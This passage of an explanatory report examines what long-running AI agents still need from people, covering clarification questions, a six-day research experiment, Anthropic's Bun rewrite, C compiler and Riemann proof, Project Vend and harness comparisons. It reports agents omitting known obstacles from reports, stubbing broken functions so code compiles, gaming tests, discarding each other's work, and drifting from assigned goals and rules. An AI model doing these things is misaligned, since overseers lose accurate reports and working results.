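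The third reading is the cheapest to reverse and leaves the other two possible, so a careful worker might copy the invoices across and raise the question later. In general, it makes sense to ask when

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a question costs $50 of the director's time, a mistaken write-off costs $20,000 on average, and copying the invoices by mistake costs $400. The agent should ask before a write-off unless it is at least 99.75% sure, but it can copy the invoices once it is 87.5% sure. If it is 95% sure about each, it should ask about the write-off and copy the invoices without asking.

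This is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and only someone who knows the company may be able to judge how much harm a mistake would do. Questions also become a greater burden when one person supervises many agents. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once and over 10% were running at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. A researcher with sixteen agents would have to answer a question about every four minutes if each agent asked one an hour.

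### Guesses, permissions and unreported problems

Agents don't seem to ask often enough. They guessed instead of asking on the office tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, and they often didn't ask for clarification when a task was garbled in the team runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November 2026, shows some signs of improvement. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi, it scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx test, about four times the previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

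Asking for permission is different from asking what someone means, but it can also expose a misunderstanding. A director who is asked "May I cancel 1,200 invoices?" will notice at once if the agent has misread her. The GDPx score combines permission with privacy, so it doesn't show how often the model asks when it should. A good measure would also have to count needless questions, because an agent could avoid every wrong guess by asking about everything.

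Agents also need to tell clients about problems without being asked. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If an agent doesn't mention that it couldn't match 40 of the invoices to a customer, the director has no reason to step in.

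### Six days on an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents' judgement on work where the client can state the question but can't say what a good answer looks like. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables of data, have shifted away from the data it was built on.

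Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate computing credits and full web access for each question. The original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions. Neither original paper was public, so the agent could not look up the findings.

The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

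The graders objected mainly to the agents' choice of evidence and their conclusions. The agents relied on small data sets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion a huge leap.

The agents abandoned their ideas too early. They started with the most ambitious one, tested it on little data, dropped it when the test failed and moved on to a safer one, so they ended up with the weakest. A small calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and a small experiment confirms right ideas 40% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time. If the experiment fails, the chance that the idea is right becomes

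0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39%

That is still well worth a second test. If the experiment were large enough to confirm 90% of correct ideas, a failure would lower the chance that the idea is correct to about 10%, and it would be sensible to move on.

Later, the agents made the opposite mistake and persisted too long. A reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the data was hand-picked, but it listed them among many minor points. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, although one had more than 100 hours left when it ruled out the last of its six approaches. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

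Kirgis and colleagues ran the TabPFN question again with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent did find a real data set that had shifted. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. The agent's paper still made no new contribution.

The study was very small, with two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they acknowledge. The study also had no human comparison, and a good researcher might not produce a NeurIPS paper in six days either. But one agent stopped seven hours before the deadline, after another rejection and with most of its budget left, which a good researcher probably would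 not do.

The team also disagrees about the causes. Some members see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or an agent stuck on its first idea. The remedy depends on the cause, since an agent that is merely stuck might do better if a fresh copy restarted the project. The agents in the study could have started such copies but rarely used them this way.

### How the assignment changes along the way

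The same runs provide some evidence of drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing its original goal or following its original rules. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents how long to explore before committing to an approach. The agent working on the personas question planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the single review that the team had bought for it.

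Kirgis and colleagues blame the agents' carelessness on the loss of instructions during compaction. That is plausible, because the agents acknowledged the rules at first and ignored them later. The harness bug also forced the session to restart 14 times in one run and five times in the other, losing context each time. But Codex reread its instructions on every turn, and the GPT-5.6 Sol run still ended with misformatted figures and no appendices. Forgetting therefore probably doesn't explain all of the carelessness.

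Agents can also drift from the goal they were given. The agent was asked to design a detector, but after its attempts failed, it set out to show that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about that. David Africa, who graded the other paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Each change may have looked reasonable on its own. In the billing project, an agent that has trouble converting the special prices might similarly deliver a thorough report on why they can't be converted.

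The experiment probably encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure. Even so, a researcher who had to hand in a paper could have gone back to the original question while there was time.

### Who has the ideas at OpenAI

Agents at OpenAI work under people who can redirect them, which makes it possible to ask where the direction comes from. For its November 2026 report, the company asked researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its latest models. Infobae gives their answers by team:

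| Team | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training | People had all the main ideas | Researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex |
| Post-training, which shapes how the model behaves, and safety monitoring | People had all the main ideas | People had all the main ideas |

One pre-training researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

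Credit for an idea is hard to assign after a conversation, and researchers may remember their own part best. The question also covers only ideas that somebody considered central, so an agent could make hundreds of small choices about data or settings without appearing in the table. The change in one team between two releases less than three months apart is too little to establish a trend.

The researchers' complaints resemble those of the NeurIPS authors. Some said that agents lack research taste, a sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing. TechRadar also reports weak experiment planning, poor software quality and assignments that looked finished but needed substantial correction.

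OpenAI's September report measured direction differently, by sorting agents' output into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up what OpenAI calls a minimal fraction of the output tokens. Fortune (2026) reported this as a minimal share of the work that researchers hand off, but a share of tokens isn't quite the same as a share of work. An instruction to stop one experiment and double the data for another takes a dozen words, while the code to carry it out may take thousands. Planning would therefore be a small fraction of the tokens even if agents made many of the decisions.

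Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar distinction before GPT-6 Astra came out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he let agents run experiments that would once have taken him a week to code, but would not let one "take the reins and design the whole thing."

### Is judgement improving too?

Infobae and ixbt.com both report that an OpenAI researcher still felt better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last. In a separate survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. That shows how useful the agents have become, but a researcher could prefer them for their speed and still choose all the ideas to pursue.

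People who study agents have also been too pessimistic in the past. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before the experiment, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents resolved almost all of their errors.

GPT-6.2 Astra set a new record on TasteVal, a test of research taste in experiments. The record's significance is doubtful, since thezvi notes that the test may mainly measure experimental design and that the model may have had access to leaked material. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model's documents follow clients' templates and the conventions of each field more closely. If so, the model has become better at meeting unstated requirements, since clients rarely spell out conventions such as those of accounting.

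The feedback that thezvi collected from early users was mostly negative. Thezvi's author finds the model brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants, and he thinks it often goes beyond its assignment. The company Every, by contrast, found that the model stopped too soon when asked to build software from start to finish. Other users were delighted, including one who used it to finish a maths project after two months of work with another model. These are only anecdotes from people who chose to comment, and they did not all try the model on the same tasks.

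Agents' judgement may not improve as quickly as their programming has unless someone can grade it. Developers can train a model on code by rewarding programs that pass tests. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic judge of research could drive fast progress in the same way. All but one of their AI reviewers rejected every draft from the agents' main runs. The exception was a lenient tool that recommended accepting early versions. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

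In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the researchers disagreed about how far such training can go. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguished research with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can state the target in advance. His example of open-ended science was the decision to train a model simply to predict the next piece of text, which led to GPT. At the time, this was not an obvious step towards intelligence on any existing score.

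OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all mental work on a computer in perhaps three to four years, but he thinks people will still define what they want. An agent with better judgement could recognise that most companies would write off a small debt after two years, but the finance director may want to pursue it anyway, and that is her decision.

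### When the agent isn't allowed to finish

Some tasks need a person even when the agent has the skill to do them. An agent may know which refund a customer should get but have no login for the payment system. It may draft a contract that only a director can sign. Kirgis and colleagues had to give their agents credentials, and they could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits what the model will do in AI research.

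Other people can also refuse to deal with an AI agent. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Shivam summarises a Reuters report on Muse, Meta's personal agent, which phones American businesses to book appointments or ask for quotes. One Meta employee found that an insurance company kept hanging up after recognising an AI caller. Meta then let half of its employees try a "human concierge", in which Muse hands the request to a trained contractor who makes the call.

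A Meta vice-president reported that the human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time in tests and that AI alone succeeded less often, but the account gives no figure for the AI. It also doesn't separate calls where the business refused to talk to a machine from those where Muse misunderstood an answer. A better model would help with misunderstandings but would do little about refusals. Meta says it is working with merchants to improve the calling feature.

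Google used a similar arrangement for Duplex, its system for booking restaurant tables by phone. Google designed Duplex to detect when it could not complete a call and signal an operator. In 2019, a person began about a quarter of the calls and had to step in on 15% of the rest. People therefore took part in about 36% of calls (25% plus 15% of 75%), even though Duplex handled only a few narrow kinds of request.

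Handing a task to a person creates its own problems. Meta employees worried that contractors might accidentally see private information, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist remark during a call. Giving the agent more access avoids the handover but makes its mistakes more harmful. An agent that can cancel invoices itself needs to be almost certain what the finance director's message meant, but a misreading does little harm if the agent can only draft a write-off for her to approve.

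## What did the largest agent-run projects need from people?

In 2026, agents also rewrote a program of half a million lines, built a compiler and produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One person at Anthropic led each project and later described it. Anthropic also had an agent run a small shop, where no test could show whether a decision was right.

The three leaders work for the company that makes the model, so they have a reason to make it look good. But outsiders can verify some of their claims by running both programs and checking the proof.

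### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, which had caused a large share of Bun's bugs.

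The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Between 3 and 14 May 2026, agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 added just over a million lines of Rust, which cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. If so, eleven days of his attention replaced about 750 days of engineers' work. He did not test that estimate, and it leaves out later work such as eleven rounds of security review.

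Sumner set the goal and made two decisions that shaped the project. He chose to replace the whole program at once, because he had learned from an earlier translation that working piece by piece leaves a lot of temporary code. He also decided that the Rust version should keep the structure and behaviour of the Zig original, so an agent that was unsure what a function should do could check the Zig code.

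Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude saved the result as a guide for the other agents. A second file listed how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory. Agents reviewed both files, Sumner read them, and the agents then tried the method on three source files.

About 50 automated workflows then divided the job by source file, later by compiler error, and finally by failing test. At the peak, 64 agents worked in four copies of the code. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning. In one case, they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released memory while another library was still using it.

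According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but none of the code worked yet. The agents spent most of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

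For most of the eleven days, he also watched the agents' output and corrected their instructions:

| What went wrong | What Sumner changed |
|---|---|
| Within about two minutes, agents ran commands that hid or discarded each other's work | He banned those commands and later divided the agents among four copies of the code |
| Agents made the code compile by replacing broken functions with empty ones | He told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long explanation |
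| Tests overloaded the machine | He limited how much memory and processing power they could use, though the machine still crashed several times |

Sumner corrected the instructions instead of the code, so each correction affected the work of dozens of agents. Counting his interventions would understate his part, because the second problem alone, if uncorrected, could have left a program that compiled but did very little.

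The new version had 19 known regressions, or things that used to work but no longer did. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a condition and also updated a list of files. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the update never happened. Reviewers comparing the two versions line by line could easily miss a mistake like this.

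Another agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some projects. The agent had marked the value as temporary in a comment, but nothing forced anyone to replace it before the release.

About 4% of the Rust code is also in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler does not enforce all of its usual rules. Still, the program works well enough for daily use in Anthropic's Claude Code, which has run on it since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code.

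### A compiler built with help from another compiler

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch. The compiler turns C source code into instructions that a processor can run, and it can build Linux 6.9, an operating system kernel, for three families of processor. The agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The work took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026).

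Carlini set the goal but did not assign the work. Each agent chose a problem and claimed it by putting a small file in a shared folder, so no other agent would start on it. The agents also recorded their progress and failed attempts in the project's files for later sessions.

According to the project's summary, quoted by skybrian (2026) in *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes*, Anthropic's researchers set the task and then "(mostly) walked away". Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback that agents received. He stresses that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise agents will solve the wrong problem. When new features began to break old ones, he added stricter automatic checks.

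His most important intervention came when the agents tried to build Linux. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test. But building Linux was one enormous task, so adding more agents would not have helped. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His test program used GCC to compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the resulting system worked, the bug was not in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it failed, an agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. If one file in 1,000 is causing the failure, halving the number of suspect files each time finds it in about ten builds. This let different agents work on bugs in different files. Some failures appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two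 particular files together, so finding them required a further search for such pairs.

The agents therefore had a way to trace a failure to its source, which agents otherwise find difficult. But this method requires a working compiler to compare against, so it would not work for the first compiler for a new language.

To build Linux for ordinary PC processors, the finished compiler still needs GCC to compile a small part that runs at start-up. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that produce the final program, were unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with its own turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the fixes often broke something else.

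Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks that as agents automate writing code, designing and maintaining it become more important. The C compiler fits that view, since the agents could pass demanding tests long before they had made a compiler that a programmer would choose over GCC.

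### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. It matters because it would limit how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), the estimate for the first trillion whole numbers is about 37.6 billion primes, which is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number counted up to, which is one million for a trillion.

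On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17.4 million lines written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. His timeline of the work covers six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. He had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, so he chose the goal.

It is harder to determine who had which ideas. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, and the main evidence is a four-page note by Alpöge. The proof builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for a similar problem in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude instead used a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

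News reports divide the credit for this step differently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Freedom Bunker reports that Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the chain. Both quote him as writing that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". It is unclear how many agents took part, how they divided the work or how often he redirected them.

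There is much better evidence that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, confirms four things:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement really express the Riemann hypothesis? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
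| Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent tools compared the two |
| Is every step valid? | Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof |

A formal proof could still assume what it is supposed to prove. Andrew Sutherland ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by confirming that the main results rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The communities' joint statement covers the original hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge's code is also meant to prove.

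The proof's main flaw was that people could not use it. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Alpöge had written that a version in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later said this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so page estimates based on that figure have no basis.

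Outsiders first tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the final result did not use. ITHome reports that this removed only about 8% and that the shortened version never compiled. The final argument made up 6.6% of the code, but it depended on most of the rest, including whole areas of mathematics that Mathlib did not yet contain.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof. They replaced definitions with their full contents, which turned thousands of separate pieces into one long chain. This exposed repetition that the boundaries between files had hidden. They simplified the chain, divided it again and replaced some sections with new arguments. Not counting comments and blank lines, the most compact version has 76,000 lines, a cut of more than 99%. A more readable version has about 300,000.

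According to the project's description, cited by ITHome, Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the shorter versions, while people gave direction and advice. Claude could safely make such drastic changes because it could use the checker to find out whether the proof still held. But the checker had also accepted the 17.4-million-line version, so someone had to decide that a correct proof was not good enough and ask for a shorter one.

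By the end of November, nobody had read the compact proof in full, and no mathematical paper accompanied it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had checked it with software and written 265 pages of explanation with help from Claude and other models. Techno-Science reports that some intermediate results still lacked a proof people could easily follow. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

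These gaps are no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true, but they leave the work unfinished. Mathematicians also want to know why it is true and to use the ideas on other problems.

### A shop with only a bank balance to check it

Project Vend gave an agent a much vaguer goal, which was to make a profit. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. A single agent chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers, answered customers and kept notes on cash and orders. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves.

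The shop's balance fell, but that did not show which decisions were wrong. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it paid. It told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the agent did not take the offer.

The agent also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. A price list that the agent could not override would have prevented this, but someone would first have had to decide that the discounts were a mistake.

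In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase with newer models, better tools and more locations. One new agent acted as chief executive and another sold merchandise. The shop rarely had a loss-making week, though the chief executive agent probably contributed little to this. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic thought a rule requiring the shop agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price mattered more. People had added that rule after seeing what went wrong without it.

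People also had to stop mistakes that the balance would not have shown in time. The agents supported signing a contract for onions to be delivered in January at a price fixed in advance, before an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar shop in its newsroom, reporters talked the agent into giving away almost everything, including a games console.

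Customers at both places enjoyed testing the agent, so an ordinary shop might have done better. The models are also more than a year old, and later ones have earned far more in *Vending-Bench*'s simulated business. But the simulated customers are less persistent than the journalists who tried to get a free console.

### What a specification and a checker can replace

The first three projects had something that the shop lacked. Before the agents started, there was already a precise description of success and a program that could test for it:

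| Project | What defined success | What checked it | What the check left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | The old program's behaviour | The compiler and 60,000 tests | Differences that no test covered |
| C compiler | The C language and existing software | Test suites and GCC | Efficiency and quality of the code |
| Riemann hypothesis | A statement in Mathlib | Lean and other proof checkers | Whether people can understand the proof |
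| Office shop | Making a profit | The bank balance | Which decisions caused a loss |

With such a check, an agent can make thousands of mistakes and correct them without asking anyone, so the person in charge can concentrate on what the check does not cover. Sumner looked for agents that were gaming the tests, and Carlini built a better test when the old ones stopped helping. In the shop, people had to judge individual sales and contracts, which is much closer to doing the job themselves.

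A billing migration falls somewhere in between. The internet provider can compare new invoices with old ones, much as Bun's tests compare its new behaviour with what users expect. But Sumner could tell his agents to keep everything the same. When the Rust version stopped ignoring a stray byte at the end of certain texts, the team restored the old behaviour. The provider doesn't want to keep everything the same and has to decide which old prices should continue. Bun's success is good evidence that agents could convert the provider's 40,000 customer records, but not much evidence that they could replace the three weeks the project lead spent asking questions.

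A clear specification and a good checker are not enough, though. Mathematicians have had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis since the nineteenth century, and it remained unproven for 167 years. These cases also don't prove that the checker was why the agents succeeded. AI companies have trained their models most heavily on programming and mathematics, so agents might have done unusually well at them anyway.

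The people in charge were unusual too. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and Alpöge had prepared for his problem for years. Someone with less experience might have missed the empty functions or chosen the wrong approach to the proof. Nobody has repeated either project with an ordinary programmer or mathematician in charge, so no one can tell how much the results depended on Sumner's and Alpöge's experience.

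### The attempts nobody writes up

These projects became well known because they worked. Suppose that ten teams attempt something equally ambitious and each has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

On average, two teams will succeed. If only the successful teams publish, readers can't know that the other eight failed.

The published accounts contain traces of such failures. According to the passage skybrian quotes, earlier Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but still fell short of what Opus 4.6 later managed. Carlini mentioned these results only after a later model had done better. Sumner did not expect his port to work when he started, and if it had failed, he might not have written at such length about the wasted week.

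Claude had also tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis before. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that this attempt did not resolve the problem but unexpectedly produced a smaller result. All 650 ideas from the first round had failed. Without the smaller result, the company would have had much less reason to mention the attempt.

People outside AI companies have even less reason to publish unfinished work. One developer, quoted by ITHome, claimed to have completed about 70% of a short version of the proof when Anthropic released its own. He was using a single GPT-6.2 Sol agent on a $100 subscription. His claim would be evidence of what agents can do on a small budget, but it appears only in a comment, and nobody can check whether the agent would have finished the remaining 30%.

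The successful projects still show that agents can do work of this size, but they don't show how often companies should expect to finish similar projects. To measure that, teams would have to announce their goal, budget and test for success before the agents start, then publish the result whether or not the project succeeds. Kirgis and colleagues came close to doing this with their two research questions, and both papers were rejected.

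## Do better models close the gaps, or does the software around them?

Sumner's agents translated Bun with a new model and about 50 automated workflows. Nobody has repeated the job with an older model or without the workflows, so it's unclear which of the two made it possible. If the next model will remember, plan and check its work well enough on its own, the internet provider should perhaps wait a few months for it instead of writing elaborate software around today's model.

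### Temporary supports or lasting structure

Anthropic's case for waiting for better models is that every part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and these assumptions go out of date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached the apparent limit of its context window. Compaction did not fix this, so the harness relied on context resets, using fresh sessions and handoff files. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become "dead weight".

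The other view is that reliability comes from the structure around the model. Osmani argues that developers have to build persistence, recovery and verification outside the model. Wu and colleagues, who built StructAgent, likewise treat reliability on long tasks as a problem of design as well as model size. Firms are a precedent, since the internet provider doesn't need an accountant who never makes mistakes if somebody else checks the totals. An extreme example with agents is MAKER, which used voting to get a fallible model through a million moves without an error.

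Anthropic's hosting service for agents lets developers replace the harness as models improve, but it keeps a permanent log of each session outside the harness. Servers can crash however good the model is, and if the harness crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event.

The service also keeps passwords where the agent's code can't reach them. Anthropic did not want to rely only on passwords with narrow permissions, because that assumes a limit on what the model can do with them. This kind of safeguard may become more important as models improve. The dispute is therefore mainly about parts that make up for a weakness in the model, such as a plan, a reminder or a check of the result.

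### One model in several harnesses

The broadest comparison comes from Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*. They ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that every guest can reach and afford. The models' average success rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, whereas the harnesses' averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. Koc and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores goes with each:

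| Source of variation | The 11 models tested in every harness | The five best models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 95.7% | 65.6% |
| Harness | 0.4% | 16.5% |
| Particular pairing of the two, plus chance | 4.0% | About 18% |

The model's share of the variation in scores depends heavily on which models the comparison includes. Adding a very weak model spreads the scores out and makes the choice of harness look unimportant. A company would normally choose among the best models, where the harness matters more. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, succeeded on 64.7% of attempts in one harness and 53.2% in another. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in one harness and lost to it by 7.6 points in another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also finds that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

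Some of these differences come from grading details. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because the answer did not name the files behind it. When Koc and colleagues dropped the requirements about sources and outdated information, the Codex harness moved from fourth place to first. Several of the researchers also maintain OpenClaw, the harness that originally came first. The tasks are short, with a median of one to three minutes per run, so they provide little evidence about projects that last for weeks.

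*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) adjusts for benchmark difficulty and finds that scores vary 5.2 times as much between models as between harnesses. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites much larger harness effects. Switching from one harness to another lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%.

These results are compatible if most widely used harnesses do the basics well. Switching between good harnesses then makes little difference, but a harness that doesn't suit the task can still halve a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* adds that public data do not show which part of a harness causes these differences, because different teams built the harnesses and they differ in many ways at once.

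### What GPT-6 Astra could carry forward

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It offers a cleaner comparison because the two harnesses differ mainly in what the model keeps from earlier moves. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

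| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, the model needed hardly any extra thinking per move, and it used about half as many tokens on the games it solved in both harnesses. Oddly, in the Standard harness the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it wrote more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept.

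TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Both the model and the harness made a large difference. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol, and changing the harness added another 36 points at maximum effort.

The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained from a similar change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The test was OpenAI's own and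 measured only the combined effect of the two changes.

A stronger model therefore still needed this support, but the support is modest, with no planner, checker or second agent. A person who forgot after every move why they had made it would play badly too. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning preserved, so the Standard harness removes something they were trained to rely on. ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures a model with the memory features its developer designed for it.

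### One harness with better models

Changing the model while keeping the harness also produces large gains. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines of code, scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. A far more elaborate harness reached only 77.6% with Opus 4.5. Scores with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the harness. This looks like good evidence that elaborate harnesses matter less as models improve, though the survey compares fewer harnesses for Opus 4.5, and higher scores leave less room for differences.

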